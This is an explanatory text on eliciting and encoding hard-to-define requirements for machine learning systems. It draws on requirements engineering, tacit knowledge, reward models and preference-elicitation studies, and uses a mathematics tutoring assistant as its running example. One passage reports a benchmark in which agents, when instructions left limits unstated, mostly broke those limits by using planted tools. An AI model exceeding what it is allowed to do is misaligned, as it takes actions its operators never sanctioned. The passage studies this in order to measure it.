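# Eliciting and encoding requirements for machine learning systems that are easy to demonstrate but hard to define

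## Requirements people recognise but cannot write down

In requirements engineering, engineers find out what a system must do and write it down so that others can build and check it. Some requirements are hard to write down. A driver can recognise a pedestrian, and an experienced teacher can recognise a kind reply to a pupil's mistake, but neither can give a rule that covers every case. When written rules are inadequate, engineers can use a learning algorithm to adjust a program from examples and judgements. They have to collect these from the people who hold the requirement and put them in a form a model can learn from.

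### Requirements and specifications

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018), the international standard for the field, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need and its constraints and conditions, and a stakeholder as any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. For systems that learn from human judgement, the most important stakeholders are the people whose needs the system must meet: its users, subject experts, and people affected by its decisions. Engineers use the term "elicitation" for drawing requirements out of these people.

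A need that nobody has stated is not yet a requirement under the standard's wording. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement more broadly, as a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment, the part of the world around the machine. Such a condition can hold or fail even if nobody has written it down. A specification is narrower, covering only the events and states that the machine and the environment share, and it contains everything a programmer needs to build the machine.

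Jackson's example is a lift. The requirement, R, is that the car stops at the floor where someone pressed the button. In the environment, E, the sensor at each floor switches on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and a car rises another 8 inches after its motor stops. The specification, S, is that the machine cuts the motor when the sensor switches on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch from the floor. Jackson wrote the relation as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that anyone who knows E and S can deduce R.

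Suppose a language model tutors pupils in school mathematics, and a pupil types that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the numerators and the denominators. The model must answer as a good teacher would. The requirement again lies in the environment, because the pupil should see the mistake and want to carry on. A full specification would have to state which replies the model may send to which messages. A teacher asked for one might offer "be kind, and don't give the answer away". Shown two replies, one that works the sum correctly and one that asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, she picks the question at once. If the pupil has failed at the same sum four times and is close to tears, she picks the worked sum. She can propose a rule for choosing between the two, but she will soon think of a pupil it does not fit.

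### Knowing more than one can tell

The teacher holds a tacit requirement, one that a stakeholder can apply to cases but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009; first published in 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Business analysts hear "I'll know it when I see it" from stakeholders with such requirements. The phrase is common enough to have an abbreviation, IKIWISI, as in Boehm's (2000) *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*. The textbook chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping* opens with a buyer who uses the phrase when an analyst asks what she needs from a new system for tracking chemicals. Analysts dread what comes next, when the developers guess, the buyer says no, and the developers guess again.

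Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on dozens of small muscular acts that she performs correctly but cannot list. Recognition works the same way. We know a face by features we could describe only vaguely, in terms that would fit millions of other people. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only when he saw film of the man walking about.

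Polanyi thought people could put part of this knowledge into words. Motion studies can identify some of the acts in a skill, and a learner can use the result. But the list is always incomplete, and a performer who attends to the parts loses sight of the whole while doing so. A teacher who reflects on her choices can likewise usually state some of her criteria, but whoever elicits them should not treat the list as the whole of her judgement.

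Requirements engineers also use "tacit" more loosely, which can mislead. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues followed a Brazilian government project for 15 months as it built a classifier to sort citizens' proposals by theme. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the team had formally recorded only 40%. They call a requirement tacit if it guided decisions without being recorded, but many such requirements are easy to write down. The most important one in the project, that the themes should follow an existing government vocabulary, takes one sentence to state but never reached a requirements document. Better note-taking would capture requirements like this, but a stakeholder who cannot say what she knows needs a different kind of help. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) groups her with the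 stakeholder who does not realise that she knows something, under the heading "unknown knowns".

### Defining, demonstrating and recognising

The abilities to define, demonstrate and recognise a behaviour are easy to confuse. Defining a behaviour means stating a rule that settles every case. Demonstrating it means producing an example oneself, and recognising it means identifying it when someone or something else produces it. A person can have any one of these abilities without the other two.

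Polanyi's paper describes an experiment that taught people to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. They could do it on demand but could neither describe nor notice it. The reverse case, in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot define or produce it, matters more for machine learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how trainers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the better one. They had no formula for a good backflip and no practical way to steer the robot's joints through one.

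| Define | Demonstrate | Recognise | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Opening a lift's doors within half a second of a signal: an attendant can do it by hand and a stopwatch settles it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Writing down twenty tosses of a fair coin: anyone can do it, but a reader cannot reliably tell a real list from an invented one |
| Yes | No | Yes | Finding the two prime factors of a 200-digit number: hopeless by hand, though multiplication checks any answer |
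| Yes | No | No | Sending the reply that will most raise a pupil's exam mark next year |
| No | Yes | Yes | Answering a pupil's mistake well, for an experienced teacher |
| No | Yes | No | The twitch too slight to feel |
| No | No | Yes | The simulated robot's backflip |
| No | No | No | Keeping a poem's tone in translation, for a publisher who does not read the language |

These abilities depend on the person as well as the task. The publisher can neither produce a good translation nor judge one, but a bilingual poet could do both, so the publisher's best option is to find one. A stakeholder's abilities also limit what an engineer can usefully ask for. Someone who can demonstrate the task can supply examples for a model to imitate, while someone who can only recognise a good result must wait for an output to judge.

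The exam case shows that a clear definition can still be unusable. "The reply that most raises next year's mark" is clear, but no teacher can identify that reply by reading. Jackson gives a similar example in which a customer asks that a lift cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An engineer can formalise this in one line, but no program can satisfy it because ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another.

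### Why "pedestrian" resists a definition

The best-known argument that a more patient analyst is not enough to make tacit requirements explicit comes from car safety. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assumes that engineers can specify each software component completely and then check it against the specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

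They tried two kinds of condition. Their sufficient condition, which would make anything that met it a pedestrian, was an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. It covers most people in the street but misses a person in a wheelchair who has lost an arm and whose head is behind a signpost. Their necessary condition, which every pedestrian would have to meet, was a height of less than 8 feet. It excludes lamp-posts but not dogs or litter bins. A definition needs a condition that is both sufficient and necessary, and they had none. A person on stilts could exceed even the height limit, as well as the 9 feet that Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) had given a year earlier in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*.

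More conditions might cover the missing cases, such as wheelchairs and hidden heads, but the terms used in the conditions are a deeper problem. Salay and Czarnecki wrote their sufficient condition in formal logic, with terms such as Leg(*l*), Torso(*t*) and Head(*h*). The formula is exact, but a computer cannot apply it to an image, because the image is an array of pixels and nobody has a definition of "leg" in pixels either. The formula therefore defines one unspecifiable concept using four others, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

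Jackson's paper explains that definitions have to end in what he called ground terms, which people can recognise reliably without further definition. "Aunt" and "second cousin", for example, can be defined using "male", "female" and "parent". "Leg" would work well enough as a ground term for a human reader, but not for a program that receives pixels, because nobody can write down how to recognise a leg from pixels. Salay and Czarnecki suggested a jointed wire-frame model of the body, which software can fit to an image, but that model also learns partly from examples.

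The terms "kind" and "give the answer away" pose the same problem for the tutoring assistant. An analyst who defines a kind reply as one that does not humiliate the pupil must then define humiliation.

A requirement that people recognise but cannot write down differs from one that is merely laborious to write down. Rob Ashmore, a fellow of the British defence laboratory Dstl, described a laborious one in *The importance of intent*, a 2019 University of York blog post. An aircraft's thrust reversers should work only on the ground. Engineers can fit a switch that detects weight on the wheels, then measure wheel rotation in case the switch breaks. They must also allow for a crosswind landing on one wheel, and for a wet runway on which the wheels slide without turning. The list is long, but each item can be reduced to something a sensor can measure.

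### How much written criteria miss

The pedestrian argument shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including software, law, journalism and fiction, and arranged them into 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a paper would win a prize. For each task they built three predictors. The first used programs that check features of the text. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied. The third learned directly from the texts and the judgements, and also used the criteria scores where they helped.

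Their yardstick was the chance that a predictor ranks a text people preferred above one they did not, where 0.5 is guessing. The share of preference that words can carry is then

(score with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (score with direct learning − 0.5).

By this measure, programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

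When Spangher and colleagues predicted readers' votes for short stories, adding criteria narrowed the gap but did not close it. Raising the number of criteria from 8 to 144 increased the score from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668. The predictor that learned directly started at 0.79 and fell towards an estimated 0.73 as the researchers removed misleading cues from the data. They claim to have shown only that the rival explanations they tested do not account for the gap, not that it consists of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. The gap also grew with the number of people behind each judgement, so one teacher's standard may be easier to write down than a crowd's.

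The usefulness of written criteria also depends on who or what applies them. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* predicts that language models will do badly on tacit matters because unspoken needs seldom appear in their training text. The humour results suggest otherwise. Written criteria captured about 85% of the preference in votes for jokes, and one of the strongest criteria was how shareable a joke is. A programmer could do little with that criterion, but a language model has apparently learned enough about jokes to apply it.

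### From a judgement to a changed model

Ashmore also writes that machine learning suits situations where people can collect or produce examples of the desired behaviour but cannot describe it precisely. The lack of a specification is therefore often the reason for using machine learning, and Salay and colleagues even suggested that perceiving human categories such as "pedestrian" may require it. The examples then serve as a partial specification, though a finite set of them leaves the desired behaviour undefined in most cases.

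A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training signal is the information, such as labels, scores or rewards, that the learning algorithm uses to adjust them. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) describes two main ways of using a training signal with human guidance. In supervised learning, people provide inputs paired with correct outputs, and the algorithm changes the numbers until the model's outputs come close to the correct ones. A teacher who writes good replies to a few hundred student mistakes supplies this kind of signal. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs each receive a reward, and the algorithm changes the numbers to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy because it acts as a rule that maps situations to actions. For the tutoring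 assistant, a situation is the conversation so far and an action is a reply.

Reinforcement learning needs far more rewards than a teacher has time to give. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model, the reward model, to predict what the person would prefer. For the tutoring assistant, the policy first writes several replies to the same mistake. The teacher reads two of them and picks the better one, and the software stores her choice. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until it gives higher scores to the replies she picked. The reward model then scores thousands of new replies that she never sees, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. The teacher then chooses between some of the changed policy's replies, and the process repeats.

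## Deciding what to state and what to show

Examples and judgements take up a stakeholder's time, so it makes sense to use them only for requirements that need them. Before collecting any, an engineer should decide for each requirement whether to write it as a rule, write part of it as a rule, or convey it by examples alone.

In their work on cars, Salay and colleagues advised engineers to program whatever they can specify completely, use machine learning for the rest, and write a partial specification for the learned part wherever possible. Applying this advice to a single requirement means asking the stakeholder four questions.

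1. Can she state a test that a program could apply to information the system will have, and would she accept its verdict in every case she can think of? If so, program the test.
2. If not, can she name something that every acceptable output must have, or that no acceptable output may have? If so, write that part as a rule and use examples for the rest.
3. If she can do neither, can she produce good outputs, or pick them out when she sees them? If so, collect examples.
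4. If she cannot do that either, leave the decision to a person, or replace the requirement with one that somebody can judge.

Unlike the car engineers, a developer using a language model can write the requirement, even one as loose as "be kind", into the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each request. The developer still has to find out how the model applies the instruction, because the wording doesn't specify what to do in each case.

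In *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026) describe how they decided which requirements to assign to learned models. They were designing software to help a British law enforcement agency identify suspects in online child sexual abuse cases. They derived 557 distinct goals from interviews with 11 investigators and kept 30 as requirements for a prototype. They assigned 15 to learned models, 13 to ordinary software and two to the investigators. A goal could go to a learned model only if the text of a case showed signs of it and people had labelled examples of it. Goals that depended on facts outside the text, or on legal thresholds, went to people or ordinary software.

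The investigators used terms such as "high harm" and meant different things by them. The team defined these terms more firmly by tying them to labels that psychologists and linguists had given to passages from real cases. Where no label fitted, the team added one, asked for more data or changed the goal. The sorting was provisional, and the team reassigned a goal if the model did badly at it. One narrowly defined feature had only 72 labelled examples, and a standard language model trained on them was correct on only 62% of the passages it flagged. Such problems are common. Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, surveyed 188 practitioners, and about 57% named aligning requirements with data as one of the hardest parts of the work.

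### What a partial rule can do

Salay and colleagues' nine-foot limit on a pedestrian's height is a partial rule. If the car can estimate heights, its software can use the limit to discard a lamp-post misclassified as a pedestrian. Engineers can also build the rule into training, or check the trained model against it.

A rule that rejects pedestrian detections above a height limit removes false alarms but does not help the model detect pedestrians it misses. It would also make the car ignore a person on stilts. Ignoring a person is far worse than braking for a lamp-post, so the limit needs a wide margin.

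For the tutoring assistant, a partial rule might be that a reply must not contain the answer. When a pupil is adding 1/2 and 1/3, a program can search the reply for 5/6. The search would catch "It's 5/6, because you need a common denominator", but it would miss a reply that does everything except the last addition. It would also pass "Wrong, try again", which no good teacher would send. The teacher's examples have to cover both kinds of reply. The rule also needs an exception for a pupil who has failed four times and needs to see the sum worked. It still saves effort, because developers can use it to remove bad examples from the training data, to make the policy replace a reply that breaks the rule before the pupil sees it, and to count violations in testing.

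Salay and colleagues also mention a stricter arrangement, the "safety envelope", in which engineers define a set of behaviours known to be safe and the learned component can choose only from that set. A school could do this by having teachers approve a few hundred replies in advance. This would avoid many bad replies, but the system would have no suitable reply to a mistake that no teacher foresaw.

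### Asking what a requirement is for

Examples are useful only if they include the cases that matter, and stakeholders tend to think of ordinary cases first. In a University of York post, Ashmore suggests finding the others by asking what the requirement is meant to achieve and under what conditions it must still hold.

In his thrust-reverser example, asking about equipment failure brings up the broken weight switch, and asking about weather brings up the crosswind and the wet runway. These cases can also occur together. Suppose the engineers accept either a signal from the switches on both sides or a signal from one switch if its wheel is turning. An aircraft that lands on one sliding wheel is on the ground but meets neither test.

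Engineers can keep adding conditions to conventional software but not to a learned model, though a list of the cases those conditions would cover is still useful. Ashmore recommends asking how the training data represents each case and how the checks on the finished system deal with it. He warns that the answers may be awkward, because data on some equipment failures is hard to get or unethical to produce.

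A teacher who gives the rule "don't give the answer away" can also explain its purpose, which is to have the pupil do the reasoning. If the developer asks when that purpose would call for something other than a hint, she might mention pupils who reached the right answer by a wrong method, simply mistyped, want a correct answer confirmed, or are too upset to think. Suppose she has already written 400 example replies, and only three are to upset pupils. The developer can then ask her for more of those.

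### Guidance drawn from what experts do

Someone who studies an expert's work may be able to state a requirement that the expert cannot. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do this for mathematics tutoring.

Cho and colleagues used data that Wang and colleagues had collected from 700 real exchanges between tutors and pupils in the first five grades of American schools. Each exchange ends with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed the interviews into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the best explanation experts could give in words.

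They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write out how expert teachers decide on a reply. In one condition, it had no exchanges. In another, it had 320 exchanges, each with both the novice's and the expert's reply, and could organise the guidance in any way. In a third, it had the same exchanges but had to produce exactly three steps, to match the form of the experts' guidance.

In the first study, GPT-4o received each version of the guidance and replied to 122 mistakes it had not seen. In the second, 456 people (after exclusions) with no experience of tutoring mathematics received the guidance and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. Scores in the first study were averages of ratings for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The second study left out sounding human because people had written all the replies.

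| Guidance | Model replies: gain over no guidance | Novices: points below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Experts' own, from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Model's, without exchanges | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Model's, from 320 exchanges, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Model's, from 320 exchanges, free form | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The free-form guidance drawn from exchanges beat the experts' own guidance by 0.246 points for model replies and 0.517 points for novices. The model's other two versions did not reliably beat the experts' guidance in either study, so both the exchanges and the freedom to organise the guidance mattered, at least for GPT-4o. When the guidance drew on only one to three exchanges, the replies were unstable and scored around or below the experts' level. Scores settled above that level with many more exchanges, after which adding further ones made little difference.

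The free-form guidance beat the experts' guidance mostly on caring. It raised the caring score by 0.448 points for models' replies and 0.818 points for novices' replies, while the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either study. This is probably because of how the guidance was worded. The second of the free-form version's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. In the experts' version, encouraging the pupil is one of about ten strategies to choose from. The guidance written without exchanges also covers confidence and tone, but only near the end and in general terms, and novices who used it wrote replies that were no more caring than those written with the experts' version. A novice can follow "begin by acknowledging the effort" at once. About 60% of novices' replies under the free-form guidance opened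 with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% under the guidance written without exchanges.

It is less clear that the model had found knowledge the experts could not express. Cho and colleagues also tried two sets of general teaching tips from American college websites. Replies based on these tips scored about as well overall as replies based on the free-form guidance, doing at least as well on caring but worse on usefulness. When the model could search all 420 training exchanges, replies based on its guidance scored higher overall than those based on the tips, again because they were more useful. So although the four experts had left encouragement in the background, anyone could have found it on a tip sheet. The knowledge specific to mathematics is more likely to have been tacit, but there the model's guidance had only a small and uncertain advantage over the experts' own.

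The scores also warrant caution. Model replies using the free-form guidance scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies, which is odd if the aim is to reply as an expert would. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.787) but only moderately on usefulness (0.541). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. The study also covers only one subject, and its evidence about what experts can say comes from interviews with four people.

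Results also depended on the model. Claude 3 Haiku, a weak model from early 2024, gained nothing from guidance it wrote itself, and its replies were better with the experts' guidance. The main result held for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, but for them the versions written with and without exchanges did not differ significantly. Newer models may already contain much of the information the exchanges could provide about a subject as familiar as school arithmetic. A developer can cheaply have a model draft guidance from a few hundred expert replies and ask the teacher to correct it, since she may recognise a good rule that she would not have thought to state.

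### Requirements that nobody states

If models already know so much, a developer might leave most requirements out of the prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They gathered 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against all 20.

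In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it might affect a trip. Developers were poor at judging which requirements they needed to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements in real prompts even when those requirements were left out, and the prompts seldom included conditional requirements.

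A requirement that a model meets by default may also stop holding when the model changes. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to hold, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Developers therefore need to keep testing the requirements they leave unstated.

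Reading a few outputs is a slow way to find what is missing. Yang and colleagues work out how many a developer must read. Let *p* be the chance that a single output reveals the gap. It is the chance that the requirement is relevant, times the chance that the model then violates it, times the chance that the developer notices. The probability that *N* outputs all fail to reveal it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so to find the gap with 95% probability she needs

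*N* = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *p*).

If a requirement is relevant to 20% of inputs, the model violates it on half of those, and the developer always notices, then *p* is 0.1. She must read 29 outputs. In a made-up example where one pupil in 50 is upset and the assistant handles half of those pupils badly, she must read 299. A teacher who thinks about the requirement's purpose may think of the case of an upset pupil in a minute.

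Newer models do no better when they have no way to guess an unstated requirement. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 48 computer tasks to agents (models that act through software tools) built on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Agents kept to the limits on what they could do in 98.7% of runs when the instructions stated those limits and in 4.7% when they did not, although they completed as many tasks either way. Across all the kinds of gap tested in the instructions, agents asked for clarification in about a tenth of runs with three of the four control programs and about a quarter with the other. The 4.7% figure is so low partly because Huang and colleagues planted tools that would break the unstated limits. It applies to local facts, such as which files are off limits, and much less to general good practice.

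*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gives similar evidence for agents that search for information and write reports. Leaving out limits on the scope of a question usually lowered the quality of their answers more than leaving out the user's preferences. A tutoring model can probably guess that it should be encouraging, but it cannot guess that a particular class has not yet learned common denominators, so the developer must tell it.

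### The cost of stating everything

Putting every requirement into the prompt is risky because models tend to meet a smaller share of them when the list is long. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated one at a time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, as when an explanation of code had to suit beginners and also describe its error handling. The models simply overlooked others. Yang and colleagues saw a similar fall in lesson planning and health advice, and their findings also held for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

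Models from 2026 cope better, depending on whether each requirement applies to one section or to the whole text. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drafting documents under many requirements at once. When each requirement applied to one named section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94, Claude Opus 4.8 0.90 and Claude Fable 5 0.88. When the requirements applied to the whole text, none of the 17 models tested scored above 0.85, even though there were far fewer requirements. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so the scores are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that the tutoring assistant may have trouble following many requirements, because its replies are too short to divide into sections.

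Smaller models do much worse. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), the share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed fell to 20% when the prompt contained 20 of them. In one case, it followed an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, which made four other instructions impossible to follow. Average scores also overstate how useful the models are, because a user usually needs an output that meets every requirement. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), even the strongest of 15 models met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven.

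Yang and colleagues had some success choosing which requirements to leave out of a prompt. They used a search program to try different subsets of the requirements, and scored each prompt on the full list, including the requirements it did not state. The chosen prompts were over 40% shorter and met 3.8% more of the requirements on average. A developer can do a rough version of this by hand, stating the local facts, limits and conditional cases, leaving out what the model reliably does anyway, and testing for all of it.

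### Six requirements for the tutoring assistant

The table sorts six requirements for the assistant. The word limit and the number of attempts are invented.

| Requirement | What to state | What to show | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep replies under 60 words | All of it, as a check in code | Nothing | A program can count words, and the teacher accepts the count every time |
| Get the mathematics right | A check in code that every equation in the reply is true | Replies that quote a pupil's false equation in order to correct it | The check would wrongly reject those replies, because a program cannot easily tell quoting an error from agreeing with it |
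| Do not give the answer away before the third attempt | A search for the answer in the reply, and a count of attempts | Hints that leave enough for the pupil to do, beside hints that leave too little | A reply can give the answer away without containing it |
| Tell a member of staff if a pupil may be in danger | The instruction itself, and a list of phrases that always trigger an alert | Indirect ways in which pupils reveal that something is wrong | The case is rare and conditional, so a model may miss it if nobody states it, and a person should decide what to do |
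| Be kind about the mistake | A short instruction to acknowledge what the pupil tried | The teacher's own replies, including some to upset pupils | Any definition of "kind" needs other words just as hard to define, though a concrete first step helps |
| Choose between a question and a worked sum | Nothing at first | Pairs of replies to the same mistake, with the teacher's choice | She chooses easily but soon finds an exception to any rule she proposes |

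## Questioning stakeholders with examples and edge cases

An elicitation session collects the teacher's decisions about particular pupils and any reasons she can give for them. The main constraint is usually her time. For *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2021) interviewed four data scientists about learning from experts in fields such as law and disaster recovery. One of the four got about an hour a week with the expert.

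### Running a session

The developer first chooses the cases. A random sample contains many near-duplicates, so Park and colleagues used software to group similar texts into clusters. They made as many clusters as the expert had time to review cases, and took the text closest to the centre of each. Clustering finds typical cases but can miss rare ones. The developer should add those by hand, starting with the pupils the teacher mentioned when asked the purpose of her rule, such as the one who mistyped and the one too upset to think.

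For each case, the teacher first says which reply she would send, then explains why. If she states a rule first, she may judge the remaining cases by that rule instead of by what she would do in class.

Park and colleagues compared five ways of asking for a reason. They used restaurant reviews already labelled positive or negative, and members of the public stood in for experts. The times below come from twelve people in a laboratory, with only three to five people per method. Seven data scientists then ranked the methods by how useful the results would be to them, and the highest possible score was 35.

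| What the expert does | Average time (seconds) | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the words that justify the label | 39 | 12.5 |
| Highlights words and assigns them to a concept, such as "food is tasty" | 37 | 22.5 |
| Does the same, but marks the topic ("food") and the description ("tasty") separately | 82 | 30 |
| Shortens the text to what justifies the label | 107 | 17.5 |
| Edits the text until the label no longer fits | 107 | 22.5 |

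Plain highlighting is quick, but the data scientists got the least from it. In a follow-up with 88 online workers, people who highlighted words also reported more stress than people who edited the text.

Editing a case until the judgement changes is a good way to find a boundary, and one of the interviewed data scientists had used it with legal experts. In conversation, the developer can make the edits. Suppose the teacher would respond with a question to a pupil who has failed twice. The developer then changes one detail at a time. The pupil might have failed three times, then four, or might have failed twice and written "I'm stupid". When the teacher switches to the worked sum, both know which detail changed the decision.

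The session can stop when new cases no longer bring up new reasons. Ten cases are probably too few. Park's laboratory participants sorted ten reviews into topics of their own, and those topics fitted further reviews in only 25 of 36 attempts. A rough target is 29 cases in a row, drawn at random from those the assistant will handle, that leave the teacher's criteria unchanged. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than one such case in ten would change them. The developer also adds edge cases by hand, because the random cases could still miss rarer exceptions.

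### Questions written by a language model

A developer who has never taught may not know which details to vary. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the questions, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE).

They describe the stakeholder's judgement as a function *f* that gives an answer for every case. A session produces a specification *s*, which here is the transcript of questions and answers, and a model uses *s* to predict her answers to new cases. Its predictions are *f̂*(*s*). A good way of questioning makes this sum small, on average over stakeholders:

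α · *C*(*s*) + β · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*)).

*C* is the stakeholder's effort, such as the number of words she types. *A* is the average gap between the predictions and her real answers, so a lower value means closer agreement. The weights α and β set how much agreement is worth a given amount of effort. Li and colleagues fixed the effort by giving everyone five minutes, then compared how well each method predicted people's answers. They did not calculate the sum when choosing questions.

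Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question. They gave GPT-4 a short description of the subject and the exchange so far, and told it to write the most informative next question. The examples for the tutoring assistant are invented.

| Kind of question | Example from the experiment | Example for the tutoring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Generated example to judge | Is it ethical to steal bread for your family from a large company that would not notice? | A pupil gets 2/5 for the third time and writes "I'm stupid". Would you show the worked sum? |
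| Yes-or-no | Is it ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child? | May the assistant ever show a full solution before the second attempt? |
| Open-ended | How do hunger and poverty affect whether stealing bread is ethical? | What do you look for in a pupil's message before deciding how much to help? |

The experiment was preregistered and had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of method and subject. The three subjects were which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions, and others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles only, two more groups labelled existing articles, chosen at random for one group and from different clusters for the other. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used each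 person's transcript to estimate the probability that they would answer yes. A method's score was how much it raised the probability given to the person's real answer, accumulated over the five minutes so that faster methods scored higher.

| Subject | Compared with asking nothing | Compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three kinds of question helped significantly | Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs, and GATE beat labelling, with open-ended questions furthest ahead |
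| Stealing bread | All three kinds helped significantly | Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs, but there were too few participants to rule out chance |
| Email addresses | Only generated examples helped significantly | Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs, which did slightly worse than asking nothing |

Written paragraphs did badly for email addresses partly because people misdescribed their own standards. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People also thought they had covered more than they had. After seeing the test cases, they lowered their ratings of their own coverage on a seven-point scale from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread. Answering GPT-4's questions took no more mental effort than writing a paragraph, and often less.

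These results favour starting with a model's questions over asking a stakeholder to write a prompt. But the groups were small, and every participant was an English speaker from the United States. The participants were also describing their own standards, whereas a teacher has to judge what will help somebody else.

### Choosing questions by expected information

Li and colleagues left the choice of question to GPT-4. Statisticians have a way to calculate it, called Bayesian optimal experimental design. The questioner keeps a list of possible descriptions of the stakeholder's preferences, written θ, with a probability for each. Entropy, *H*, measures in bits how uncertain the list is. The expected information gain of a question *q* is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after hearing the answer *y*:

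EIG(*q*) = *H*(θ) − average over *y* of *H*(θ | *y*, *q*).

In an invented example, four theories of when the teacher shows a worked sum are equally likely: after several failures, when the pupil is upset, when the mistake is one of method, or when the lesson is nearly over. The entropy over the theories is 2 bits. Asking about a case where all four predict the same reply gains no information. If the theories split three to one, the expected gain is 0.81 bits. If they split two and two, it is 1 bit, because either answer eliminates half the list. The best case to ask about is therefore a pupil who fits exactly two of the theories, such as one who is upset and has failed four times, but has made a slip in arithmetic early in the lesson.

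*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combined this calculation with GPT-4 to predict which news articles people would choose. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them. A program then created many imaginary readers with random weights on the features, and the weights varied more for features that GPT-4 had ranked higher. The program picked the question with the highest expected gain from all those that offered a choice between two options with two features each. GPT-4 put the question into plain words and added a sample article for each option. After each answer, the program gave more weight to the imaginary readers likely to have made the same choice, and drew a new set around them. It calculated these likelihoods with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the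 difference between two options' scores into the probability that someone prefers one of them.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. The combined method predicted their choices better over the course of the session than GPT-4 did with its own questions, whether those were open-ended or offered two options. Some of this advantage came from how the method made predictions rather than from its questions. When GPT-4 made the predictions from the same answers, it did worse, and its own open-ended questions then worked far better than either kind of paired question. People also gave much less useful answers when they had to interpret raw lists of features instead of plain wording.

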